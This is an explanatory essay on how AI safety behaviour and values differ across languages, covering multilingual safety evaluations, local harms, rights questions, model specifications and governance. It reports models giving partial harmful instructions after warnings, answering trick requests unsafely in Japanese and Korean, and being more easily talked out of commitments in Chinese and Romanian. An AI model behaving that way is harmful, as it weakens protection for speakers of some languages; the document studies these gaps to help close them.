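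Safety training can be less effective when people write in languages other than English, particularly those with little training data, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Four groups of requests concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and a fifth group consisted of attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Human reviewers rated an average of 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7%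 of the other's as acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, but the paper does not identify which model received which score. The acceptance rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the rate in English.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Scores also varied by model, differing by up to 31 points in Kiswahili on the same kind of request.

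The institutes had a third model judge the same replies to test whether an automated judge can replace human reviewers. The table covers the six languages in which the model disagreed with the reviewers more than 5% of the time.

| Language | Judge disagreed with people | What the reviewers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 18.9% | Only about half the replies to trick requests were acceptable, for at least one model |
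| Telugu | 15.0% | Some warnings came with partial harmful instructions, and some replies were incoherent |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Some warnings came with partial harmful instructions |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Refusals were often indirect, and their explanations were poorer than in English |
| French | 8.3% | The models refused about 60% of requests |
| Korean | 6.7% | Only about half the replies to trick requests were acceptable, for at least one model |

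In Japanese, the judge's error rate was larger than the overall gap between any language and English, so a test that relied on the judge alone could easily miss a real difference or report a false one. The judge's most common mistake was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. It also gave different verdicts on the English and Farsi versions of a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The gunslinger was called Caleb in the English version and had an Afghan name in the Farsi version.

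Some replies passed only because the model had misunderstood the request. That protection disappears as a model gets better at the language, so a developer can't count on it. The institutes ran most of the tests only once, often with one reviewer per language, and both models are now old.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model avoided helping with the harm 94.67% of the time with no added instructions, and 99.53% of the time with the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on Claude.ai. It refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects without those instructions, and 0.34% with them.

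These figures pool all seven languages, so a low score in one could go unnoticed. If each language had an equal share of the requests, no language could have scored below 96.7% on Claude.ai, even if the other six were perfect, so none had a large gap. Without the added instructions, the same calculation gives a minimum of 63%. A gap that large is unlikely, but the pooled figure can't exclude it. *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless rate of 97.84% and describes the differences between the same seven languages as minimal.

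All seven are major languages, so the results don't show how well Claude protects people who write in Telugu or Kiswahili. MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer* reports much larger gaps in some smaller languages. The rate of unsafe replies on hate and discrimination was below 10% in English but between 40% and 50% in several of them. Welo Data sells data services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but the Frontier Model Forum describes gaps in the same direction.

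An AI system can protect people equally across languages while wording its refusals differently. Vij and colleagues found that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where these can seem impolite. In Farsi, a model often suggested a lawful alternative without saying that it wouldn't help. The difference is only one of manner as long as the user doesn't get the harmful help.

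Some replies were softer still. When a prompt proposed denying girls an education, the English reply strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi reply said that girls could benefit from education and only subtly disagreed. The reviewer passed the Farsi reply under the guidelines but warned that such replies could reinforce sexism. The Farsi reply would probably fail the same-belief test, since a reader could take it to mean that educating girls is optional.

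### The same aim applied locally

A model that is equally committed to preventing harm everywhere can still fail to prevent a harm it doesn't recognise. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between global and local harms. A *global harm* is one that people across the world recognise as harmful, such as help with suicide. A *local harm* takes knowledge of a culture or its history to understand. The paper's example is a Filipino question that asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group in the Philippines whom the education system has left out, and a model that had never heard of them might miss the prejudice in the question.

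Native speakers wrote and labelled 7,419 harmful prompts in eight languages. They marked 34% as local overall, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. English had local harms too, at 42% of its prompts. Each group of annotators labelled its own prompts, so some of the variation may come from differences in how they understood "local".

"Local" here describes the knowledge needed to recognise a harm, not where the act is wrong. Excluding children from school because of their ethnicity is as wrong in Norway as in the Philippines. The commitment against it belongs in the fixed core, but recognising a case in the Philippines can require local knowledge, such as who the Badjao are.

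Aakanksha and colleagues also tested whether training a model on global harms helps it handle local ones, and vice versa. They trained copies of a small model, Aya 23, on data that was 15% safety examples. For each copy, those examples covered only global harms, only local harms, or both.

| Safety examples used in training | Fall in harmful replies to local prompts | Fall in harmful replies to global prompts |
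| --- | --- | --- |
| Global only | 59% | 66% |
| Local only | 71% | 78% |
| Both | 60% | 64% |

Local examples worked best on both kinds of prompt. This result is surprising and may not hold for other models, but it suggests that developers can add local examples without weakening protection against global harms.

The percentages come from GPT-4's judgements, which were too lenient. On a sample of prompts, GPT-4 rated 31% of the original model's replies harmful, while native speakers rated 57% harmful. After training on both kinds of harm, GPT-4 rated 14% harmful and native speakers 31%. The native speakers agreed that training reduced harm, by nearly half in their ratings, but they still found about twice as many harmful replies as GPT-4 did.

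Later work has made similar distinctions. The X-Value benchmark labels issues as global or regional, and Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting test prompts for each culture, because literal translation can change what is being tested. One of their Cantonese prompts was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The reviewers were judging replies for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright in Eliot's work expired in 2016, so there was nothing to infringe and a refusal to reproduce the poem would protect nobody. In Britain, his work stays in copyright until the end of 2035.

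Whether a word is a slur depends on more than the language. In South Africa, "Coloured" is a census category that many people use to describe themselves. In Britain and the United States, calling a Black person "coloured" is offensive. If a system had one list of banned words per language, its English list would either block the South African use or allow the offensive one. The aim of not demeaning people is the same everywhere, but applying it requires knowing who is speaking, about whom and where.

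Crisis services, like emergency numbers, vary by location. Piper found that three chatbots recommended domestic violence hotlines or support organisations in every language she tested, and asked the woman whether she was safe. But a woman who writes in Arabic might live in Cairo or Berlin. Until her location is clear, the model can give advice that works anywhere, such as getting to a safe place or calling someone she trusts.

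Safety scores don't necessarily test whether a French speaker in Abidjan would get a helpline number that works there, and neither of these two kinds of score for Fable 5.1 establishes it. Anthropic reports that, without added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single requests that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations, it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the time, rising to 94% with the instructions on Claude.ai.

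A model's warnings about legal risk can depend on laws that it should not endorse. A man in Toronto who asks in English how to meet other men needs ordinary dating advice. If he asks the same question in Kampala, he also needs to know that Ugandan law punishes sex between men with up to life imprisonment. The warning helps keep him safe, and the model can give it without suggesting that he has done anything wrong.

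Models can also treat harmless but unfamiliar customs as harmful. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, studied 12 small models. They used examples that people in the United States, Canada and Britain had judged to find a direction in the models' internal activations that separates right acts from wrong ones. They then gave the models 1,818 descriptions of everyday behaviour from 75 countries, such as presenting a gift of flowers with both hands, and asked whether each behaviour was socially acceptable.

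In most of the models, the further an acceptable custom lay from the "right" end of that direction, the more the model tended to reject it. For one version of Llama 2, the correlation was −0.55. The pattern was generally stronger in models trained to follow instructions and human preferences, so training a model to be good may also make it stricter about harmless customs. These models are several generations old, and the correlation doesn't establish that their idea of right and wrong caused them to reject acceptable customs. But when Ramezani and Xu shifted the models' representations of customs towards that idea, the models answered questions about culture better, which makes a causal link more likely.

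### Limits on rights in eight languages

Some human rights questions belong in the fixed core, such as whether torture is acceptable, which almost no one would defend. Others are open to reasonable disagreement, such as whether to require young people to do national service, as many democracies do. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond across this range.

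GPT-4.1 wrote 144 English scenarios in which a government limits one of 24 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Each right had a minor and a severe restriction, each set in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. In one minor case, the government requires people to do three months of paid community work after finishing their education. In one severe case, security forces detain people without charge on the basis of secret intelligence. Google Translate translated the scenarios into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu.

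Eleven models then explained in a paragraph whether each action was acceptable. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1, for strong rejection, to 5, for strong endorsement. Most models endorsed the restrictions noticeably more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, showed the largest difference, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

The researchers repeated the test in four of the languages with new scenarios based on the European Convention on Human Rights. All 11 models scored higher in Chinese than in English.

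| Model | English | Romanian | Russian | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.18 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.35 | 3.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| Average of all 11 | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.39 |

Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average gap between English and Chinese falls from 0.54 to about 0.45 points, so the gap isn't due to that old model alone. The choice of model mattered more than the language. Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter in Chinese than Qwen 3 was in English.

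Machine translation errors may explain part of the gap. In one English scenario, a hurricane leaves much of a country "without power". The Chinese version uses *quanli*, which means authority, so the country seems to have lost its government rather than its electricity. A reader of that version might well accept stronger emergency measures. In the same scenario, the government argues that surveillance in its shelters "deters" crime, but the Romanian version uses *determină*, which means that surveillance causes crime, so the policy is harder to defend in Romanian.

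Samway and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, every language averaged at least 0.92 except Zulu, which averaged 0.81. This check would miss the mistake in the Chinese scenario, because *quanli* translates back as "power". Still, Chinese scored about as well as Spanish, where endorsement was much lower, so overall translation quality doesn't explain the pattern.

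GPT-4.1 was a reasonably reliable judge. Two graduate students scored 100 of the replies, and GPT-4.1 gave the same score as one student on 80% of them and as the other on 62%. It came within a point of each student at least 97% of the time. The students gave the same score as each other on only 56%. Random errors should mostly cancel out over 144 scenarios, but a bias towards one language would not. GPT-4.1 read the non-English replies in English translation, which could have made some of them sound more approving. When another model scored replies in the original languages, the results were similar except in Zulu, where translation had pushed the scores towards endorsement.

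The researchers collected the replies between June and October 2025, and newer models have since replaced those they tested. Model size made no consistent difference to the gap within three families of models, so larger models alone probably won't close it. It is unknown whether newer training methods have done so.

### Cultural fit or failure

The study didn't survey any Chinese or Hindi speakers, so it can't show whether Chinese speakers give more weight to public order, which might justify the higher scores in Chinese as adaptation. Its only comparison with people used four computer science students, too few to represent English speakers, who rated 20 scenarios in English. They averaged 2.86, but one averaged 2.10 and another 3.60, a difference almost three times as large as the average gap between English and Chinese.

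The pattern also has no obvious cultural explanation. China and India have very different political systems and traditions of public debate, yet scores rose in both languages. State media in the training data might contribute to the Chinese result, as it did for questions about China's government, but these scenarios didn't name a country.

A further experiment by Samway and colleagues gives some evidence of failure. They instructed the models to act as staunch defenders of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 largely resisted in English, with an average score of 2.4, but its answers shifted more in Chinese and Romanian. The researchers suggest that its safety training in English may not have carried over fully to these languages. Cultural norms don't justify the difference, since none call for a model to be easier to talk out of its commitments.

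Even a close match with local opinion would not justify variation on the most serious restrictions. If most people in a country approved of secret detention, many of the detainees would still speak that country's language, and their protection should not be weaker because their neighbours approve. The second of the four questions for sorting differences is whether a variation weakens anyone's protection. By that test, greater acceptance of secret detention when the system answers in Chinese is a failure, whatever caused it.

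People who care about rights disagree about whether compulsory community service is justified, and a country's history and needs may reasonably affect the answer. But history and needs depend on the country, and a model that approves of the scheme in Hindi and objects to it in English has responded only to the language. To find out whether any of the variation is cultural adaptation, researchers would have to correct the translations and ask Chinese and Hindi speakers in several places to rate the same scenarios. It would be good evidence of adaptation if the models' scores followed those people's views on minor restrictions and stayed constant across languages on severe ones.

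Together with Ramezani and Xu's results, the study suggests that models can reverse the division between core and local values. Some are too strict about harmless customs, which belong in the local layer, while others are more tolerant in some languages of restrictions on basic rights, which belong in the core. The two studies used different models, so no single system has yet shown both faults.

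### Four policies on contested questions

Abortion is a *contested question*, meaning that informed people and societies disagree about it. A developer could have a model give the same verdict everywhere, give the local majority's verdict, present a range of views, or decline to take sides.

Suppose Lucía lives in San Salvador and thinks women should be able to choose an abortion. Astrid lives in Stockholm and thinks abortion is wrong. Each holds a minority view in her country, and each asks a model in her own language whether abortion is wrong.

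If the model always replies that abortion is acceptable, it agrees with Lucía and tells Astrid that she is mistaken. The reverse happens if it always replies that abortion is wrong. A constant position at least treats people consistently, and it can support someone whose neighbours all disagree with her. But it depends on the developer being right, and the developer has no special claim to be right about abortion. It would be using its reach to settle a dispute that people are still entitled to argue about.

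An AI that follows the local majority tells both women that they are mistaken. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of users, and 80% of people in one think abortion is wrong while 80% in the other think it is acceptable. An AI that gives the same verdict in both countries contradicts 80% of users in one and 20% in the other, or half overall. An AI that gives the local majority's verdict contradicts only 20%, which might look like a success in a user satisfaction survey. But that 20% includes every dissenter in both countries, and they already hear the opposite view from most people around them.

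A model that sets out a range of views can give both women the strongest arguments on each side. Lucía learns that there are serious arguments for her view, and Astrid learns that hers doesn't depend on ignorance of the facts. But if the model includes only opinions common in El Salvador, Lucía's may get only a sentence at the end. The model should therefore describe the same main positions in Spanish and Swedish, and can mention separately which is more common where the user lives.

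In Piper's test, every chatbot typically declined to say whether it agreed or disagreed about abortion or the existence of God, whatever the language. On less clear-cut questions, refusals varied by language. Models that refused once or twice in three attempts in English, and often in French, generally gave an opinion every time in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. Three attempts is a small sample, but the pattern doesn't match the usual division between languages with more and less training data.

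A bare refusal also affects the two sides unequally. A woman in San Salvador who shares the majority's view can find it defended almost anywhere, while Lucía may have nobody to discuss hers with. A model can decline to give a verdict and still provide facts. If Lucía is pregnant and ill, avoiding the whole subject could leave her in danger, because she needs to know the medical risks and that the law in El Salvador bans abortion even to save a woman's life.

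On most contested questions, the best policy is for a model to explain the main positions fairly without giving a verdict, do this the same way in every language, and add whatever the user needs to know about local law and services. Some users who want a straight answer will find this evasive. The model can still help a user argue for her own view, as long as it would help her opponents equally well.

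Anthropic (2026) measures this kind of fairness with 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 political topics. The requests in each pair differ only in their political side. For example, a request about healthcare policy comes in a Democratic and a Republican version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave answers of similar depth and quality 97.9% of the time without added instructions and 99.0% on Claude.ai. It acknowledged opposing views less often, at 41.4% and 60.2% respectively. A model can therefore be very even-handed between users while giving each of them a one-sided answer. Such an answer may be what Astrid wants if she asks for an essay against abortion, but it isn't enough if she asks what to think. The healthcare example is also American, and a model could treat Democrats and Republicans equally well but have little information about the sides in a Swedish or Salvadoran dispute.

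A model can still take a position on some disputed practices. In tests of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model challenged attempts to justify child marriage, acknowledging its underlying causes and presenting evidence against it. This seems right, even for users in places where many people accept the practice, because a child can't meaningfully consent and may suffer for the rest of her life.

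It is harder to classify a statement Piper took from the World Values Survey, that people who "dress, act or identify as the opposite sex" should be treated like anyone else. The chatbots often declined to answer, but when they answered, they typically agreed strongly. Only 12% of the people surveyed agreed strongly. If a model treated the statement as an open question, a transgender user who asked about it could get a debate over whether she deserves equal treatment.

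A developer might reasonably put protecting transgender people from violence and humiliation among the system's core values, and treat the rules for women's sport as a contested question. Some people on each side would reject that division. The developer can't avoid the choice by adapting the system's values to each language, because a transgender woman who writes in Arabic can be harmed as much as one who writes in English.

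## How to write the division into a specification

If a developer wants a model to keep some commitments in every language and adapt the rest, it has to write down which are which. Leading developers already publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI has a rule on how far its models may adapt to a country, while Anthropic acknowledges that its constitution leaves open the question of differences between languages.

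### OpenAI's localisation policy

*Localisation* means adapting a product to the language, laws and customs of a place. Few countries can build a leading AI model themselves, so OpenAI offers to adapt its own through its OpenAI for Countries programme. One pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that draws on local curricula and teaching methods.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets two kinds of limit on such adaptation. The red lines apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used for manipulation or large-scale exclusion. It also commits to protecting users' privacy.

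OpenAI makes further commitments only for the products it offers directly to the public, such as ChatGPT. In these products, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds.

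Suppose two students in Tallinn ask ChatGPT why Estonia lost its independence in 1940, one in Estonian and the other in Russian. ChatGPT may address them differently and refer to their textbooks, but both should learn that the Soviet Union occupied and annexed the country. The word "balance" also rules out misleading emphasis, such as a long account of Soviet security concerns followed by half a sentence on the annexation.

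The rule is less clear about what counts as tone, since a hint and a plain statement can leave readers with different beliefs. To apply the rule, OpenAI would need something like the same-belief test.

### Who can change which rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority, and a rule at a higher level overrides one at a lower level. The table lists these levels with examples from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). "Developers" here are companies that build apps on OpenAI's models.

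| Level | What it covers | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Firm prohibitions, such as on helping to build a bomb | Only OpenAI, by rewriting the Spec |
| System | Rules that depend on the product or the user's age | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Instructions for a particular app | The app's developer |
| User | Truthfulness and objectivity | Users and developers, by explicit instruction |
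| Guideline | Tone and style | Users and developers, explicitly or by implication |

Under the Spec, localisation may change only the guideline level, except for legal compliance, which fits the division between a fixed core and a local layer fairly well. Writing in Hindi might imply that a user would like a warmer reply, but it isn't an explicit instruction to be less truthful. A model that follows the Spec could therefore open its Hindi reply with encouragement, but it couldn't call a failing business promising.

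OpenAI lets users and developers switch off truthfulness, reasoning that people sometimes want a different factual stance and that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. This works when the person giving the instruction is also the reader, as when someone asks for a one-sided debate speech and knows it will be one-sided.

It works less well when a developer gives the instruction, because the app's users may never see it. Suppose a ministry builds a citizens' advice app on OpenAI's models and instructs the model to praise the government's record, but only in the national language. The rule about substance and balance wouldn't automatically prevent this, because OpenAI encourages developers to follow its consumer commitments but doesn't require them to. The red line against manipulation and OpenAI's separate usage policies might apply. OpenAI points out that people can use ChatGPT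 instead, but that helps only those who suspect a problem and can get ChatGPT where they live.

The part of OpenAI's core that covers every deployment is mostly about severe harm. A developer who agrees that honesty belongs in the core should make its honesty rule binding on anyone who adapts the model for the public, except in fiction and other uses where readers know what they are reading.

OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the levels of authority fundamentally the same. The rule limiting localisation is among the red-line principles, so it appears to have survived.

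Some of the changes do affect the local layer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules and that style should now depend more on users' preferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care now includes following relevant social and professional norms. These changes give a model more room to adapt, but somebody still has to decide which norms are relevant. If most employers in Lucknow call their cleaners *tum*, a model could treat this as a norm to follow or as a slight to avoid.

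### Whether Claude's constitution has a culture

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude's constitution describes core values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary across languages. The company aims instead for Claude to apply good judgement in context. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

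Judgement can handle cases that no rule covers, such as a great-uncle who finds respectful pronouns cold. But warmth and honesty are both on Anthropic's list, and in its study Claude's replies differed most between languages in how they balanced warmth against rigour. An encouraging Hindi reply and a critical Russian one could both count as faithful to the constitution. Without a rule about the balance, neither Anthropic nor its users can tell whether the difference is a fault.

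Leaving the matter to the model's judgement also raises the question of whose judgement it has learned. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) compared Claude Sonnet's answers to 55 World Values Survey items with data from 90 countries. The items covered six areas of life, and countries differ widely on them. Claude received them both as survey questions and as realistic requests for advice.

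Claude's answers were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries, but on most items they fell outside the range of all 90 countries. When users described their cultural background, Claude framed its answers differently but took the same positions, and the measured effect was indistinguishable from zero in all 12 countries tested. Removing the standing instructions made Claude refuse more often but didn't change the values in the answers it gave. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, had the same profile.

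Pourdavood concludes that a constitution written within the culture that already dominates the training data may entrench that culture's biases. The experiment is good evidence that Claude has a cultural profile, but much weaker evidence that the constitution produced it. Other companies' models also lean towards Western opinion, so the training text could explain much of the result. Only Anthropic could isolate the constitution's effect, by comparing versions of Claude trained with and without it.

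The finding that Claude lies outside the range of national averages is also less strange than it sounds, because an individual can too. Suppose that in each country between 30% and 70% of people rate the acceptability of divorce 10 out of 10, and everyone else rates it 1. The national averages then run from 3.7 to 7.3, so anyone who answers 10 falls outside their range, even though millions of people give the same answer. A model that gives much the same answer each time is more like one person than like a national average.

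The finding that Claude didn't adjust to the user's background conflicts with *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, in which naming a country shifted Claude strongly towards collectivist values. The two studies addressed different questions, and it isn't clear which result is more typical of ordinary conversations. A lack of adjustment isn't always bad, since a user's background should change some advice but never the fixed core. A specification has to distinguish these cases, which a list of values can't do alone.

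### A clause in four parts

A more useful clause would state the commitment, what must stay constant, what may vary, and what cue permits the variation. The table lists these parts for four subjects.

| Subject | Commitment | Must stay constant | May vary | Cue that permits variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | Leave the user with a true picture | The decisive facts, how certain they are, and what readers conclude | Order, softening and encouragement; how much the user hears | Prompt language for manner; an explicit request to hear less |
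| Address forms | Address everyone with respect | Equal respect whatever a person's job, caste or sex | Pronouns, titles and verb endings | Prompt language for the default; the user's stated wishes or relationships for exceptions |
| Crisis advice | Help keep the person safe | Taking the danger seriously, giving no help with self-harm, and offering steps that work anywhere | Helplines, services and legal warnings | The user's location; language only if nearly all its speakers live in one country |
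| A contested question, such as abortion | Explain the main positions fairly, without a verdict | The same positions in similar depth, and the same medical facts | Local law and services; a note on local opinion | The user's location; an explicit request for one side's case |

The last column is important because it names the cue that permits each difference. A clause that only allowed advice to "reflect local norms" would let a developer excuse almost any difference after the fact. When the clause names a cue, the developer has to show that the cue was present and that it permits the particular change. The prompt language alone permits little beyond changes in manner, because it is a poor guide to where people live and what they believe.

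Cues can also go out of date. OpenAI's October revision adds guidance on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. A model's memory might still list a user as living in Cairo after she has moved to Berlin. For crisis advice, the clause could require the model to name the country along with the phone number, as in "If you're still in Egypt, call…", so that she notices the mistake.

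Written out in full, the clause on honesty might be:

> Leave the user with a true picture of what they asked about. In every language, include the facts their decision depends on, state the most important one plainly, and sound only as sure as the evidence allows. You may adapt the order of the facts, the forms of politeness and the amount of encouragement to the language of the prompt. Leave out a relevant fact only if the user has asked not to hear it, and tell them if they ask later.

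One such clause can serve every language, so a developer doesn't need a separate rulebook for each. Each language does need its own examples, since "state it plainly" means little until someone has seen a plain sentence in polite Japanese. OpenAI pairs many of its rules with short examples of replies that follow and break them, often on prompts near a difficult boundary. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples in the October Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about hard cases.

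An example in which a model tells Mrs Choi that her malignant tumour is benign would have this weakness. In a harder example, she has written that her son is dealing with everything except her next steps, and then asks whether to book a flight to Seoul for next autumn. She hasn't asked for her prognosis, but a sensible answer depends on it. Finding her a cheap fare without comment would leave her with a false impression, while telling her that she may not live that long would ignore what she asked for. The model could recommend a ticket she can change, because her treatment may affect her plans, and offer to go through what the report suggests about the coming year. Korean and English readers should review both versions, since an offer that sounds open in English might sound ominous in Korean.

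### Who should decide

Company staff currently make most of these choices. OpenAI lets anyone at the company comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. A group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI also collects public feedback, but outsiders have no vote.

In 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped to draft a constitution for Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project. It shared roughly half its concepts and values with the company's own constitution, according to *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024). If the public in Anthropic's home country produced a document that different, speakers of Hindi or Swahili might well do so too. Anthropic now accepts that deciding how Claude should vary by language would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers.

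A state could make the choice instead. China's directive on "socialist core values", for example, leaves it to officials. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more democratic model for national AI projects, with Denmark as its example. Citizens would contribute to a constitution, a deliberative body would revise it regularly, and each provision would carry a record of who wrote it and why.

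Their most useful idea for a model that serves many cultures is to mark every provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Settled provisions include human rights and the hard limits on any system. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a group and not just to individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. Abortion would qualify, but a dispute over whether a lunch business loses money would not, because arithmetic can settle it. One user's dislike of formal pronouns would not qualify either, because it is an individual preference. For contested provisions, the constitution keeps the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing. The same body drafts both so that the minority's version isn't badly written.

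Beltoft and colleagues also simulated the process to see whether hostile participants could corrupt it. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned people held 75% of the seats on the deliberative body. The result depends heavily on that assumption, because a government that appointed its supporters to the body could control the constitution even if no citizens were hostile.

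A national constitution also covers a country rather than a language. It could rightly give a Danish speaker and an Arabic speaker in Copenhagen the same standards, but it would have no authority over what the same model tells an Arabic speaker in Rabat. A global developer would need panels of speakers from several countries, including women, religious minorities and lower-status groups.

Such panels should have more power over some parts of a clause than others. Beltoft and colleagues borrow the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein's distinction between consulting citizens and giving them real control, and want every proposal to specify which it offers. Hindi speakers could reasonably make the final decision on how a model softens criticism in Hindi, since they are the ones who read that criticism. They should also be able to challenge the commitments that stay constant across languages and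 get a public answer. But a panel shouldn't be able to remove those commitments for its own language, because a majority of Hindi speakers could then vote to have the model address cleaners less respectfully than managers. Changing a core commitment would need agreement across the panels.

This doesn't fully solve the problem of who decides, since somebody has to choose the first panels and write their rules. Beltoft and colleagues accept that no process can authorise its own founding. The developer can at least publish how it chose the first members and let later panels change the method.

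### When local law conflicts with the core

Laws apply to places, so a specification should base legally required changes only on the user's location. If the Chinese government requires a model to leave something out, a user in Taipei who asks in Chinese should still get the full answer.

A model can follow many local laws without giving up any core commitment, as when it tells a restaurant owner in Delhi which licence he needs or follows a country's rules on storing personal data. Beltoft and colleagues would mark conflicts between legal systems as underdetermined. The constitution would require the model to operate lawfully wherever people use it, and developers would settle the details once they knew where that would be. This is sensible for data rules but doesn't help if the law requires a model to violate someone's rights.

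Laws that ban information are harder to handle. OpenAI's requirement to disclose omissions is a good minimum, because a user who knows that something is missing can look elsewhere. Disclosure is much better than the unannounced slant that state media can give to a model's answers. Still, a government could ban the notice as well as the information, and a notice is no use to someone who needs the missing facts immediately. If Lucía is ill and pregnant in El Salvador, she needs to know which symptoms are dangerous, even if a law forbade discussing them. OpenAI promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and makes no exception for local law. But Mowshowitz notes that the October Spec puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws at the root level, which no user or developer can override. The 2025 Spec directed a model to do nothing when two root-level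 rules conflict, and doing nothing could be the most dangerous choice for Lucía.

Some laws might require a model to make a false claim. The model can avoid lying by attributing the claim, for instance by writing that the law requires it to include the following government statement. It is then truthfully reporting what the government says, but the rest of the reply must still give the user an accurate picture.

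Attribution is not enough when a law requires a model to identify gay users to the police or to help find a journalist's sources. OpenAI's red lines against persecution and mass surveillance should rule this out in any country. If the government insists, the developer can only withdraw the service there. Withdrawal can harm users, who may lose useful medical and legal advice and turn to a domestic model that follows the same law without telling them. Staying and disclosing the omission may serve users better under a lesser restriction, such as a ban on one historical topic, but not under a law that requires persecution, because a notice that the model had complied would not help the people the police arrest.

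## How to train the division

Once a developer has written down which commitments should stay constant across languages, it has to train the model to keep them without making everything else uniform. The right method depends partly on where the differences between languages arise. A model might interpret a moral dilemma differently in Chinese and English, or interpret it the same way in both but reason about it differently.

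### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested these possibilities separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a prompt can specify the language. The researchers presented moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and told the models to reason in English or Chinese, which gives four combinations. Ordinary tests use only the two in which the languages match, so they can't separate the effect of the input language from that of the reasoning language.

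The researchers took 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted 1,048 from a Chinese collection. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. Nine of the 13 models completed all four combinations. Two of the others did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and two had no separate reasoning to control.

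The table gives the average change in how often the nine models judged someone to be in the wrong.

| What the researchers changed | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Language of the dilemma | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |

Most models were more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese. The main considerations in their verdicts, such as harm or loyalty, stayed in much the same order. Li and colleagues conclude that the models applied similar priorities less strictly, which should be easier to correct than a different set of priorities.

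The averages understate the effect of the dilemma's language. Changing it reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and for four of the nine models it reversed noticeably more on the Chinese dilemmas. Suppose that in 100 dilemmas, changing the reasoning language makes 10 verdicts more lenient and 3 harsher, while changing the dilemma's language makes 8 more lenient and 5 harsher. The net changes are 7 and 3, but each language change alters 13 verdicts. A developer who dealt only with the reasoning language could bring the averages together and still leave many users with answers that depend on the language they write in.

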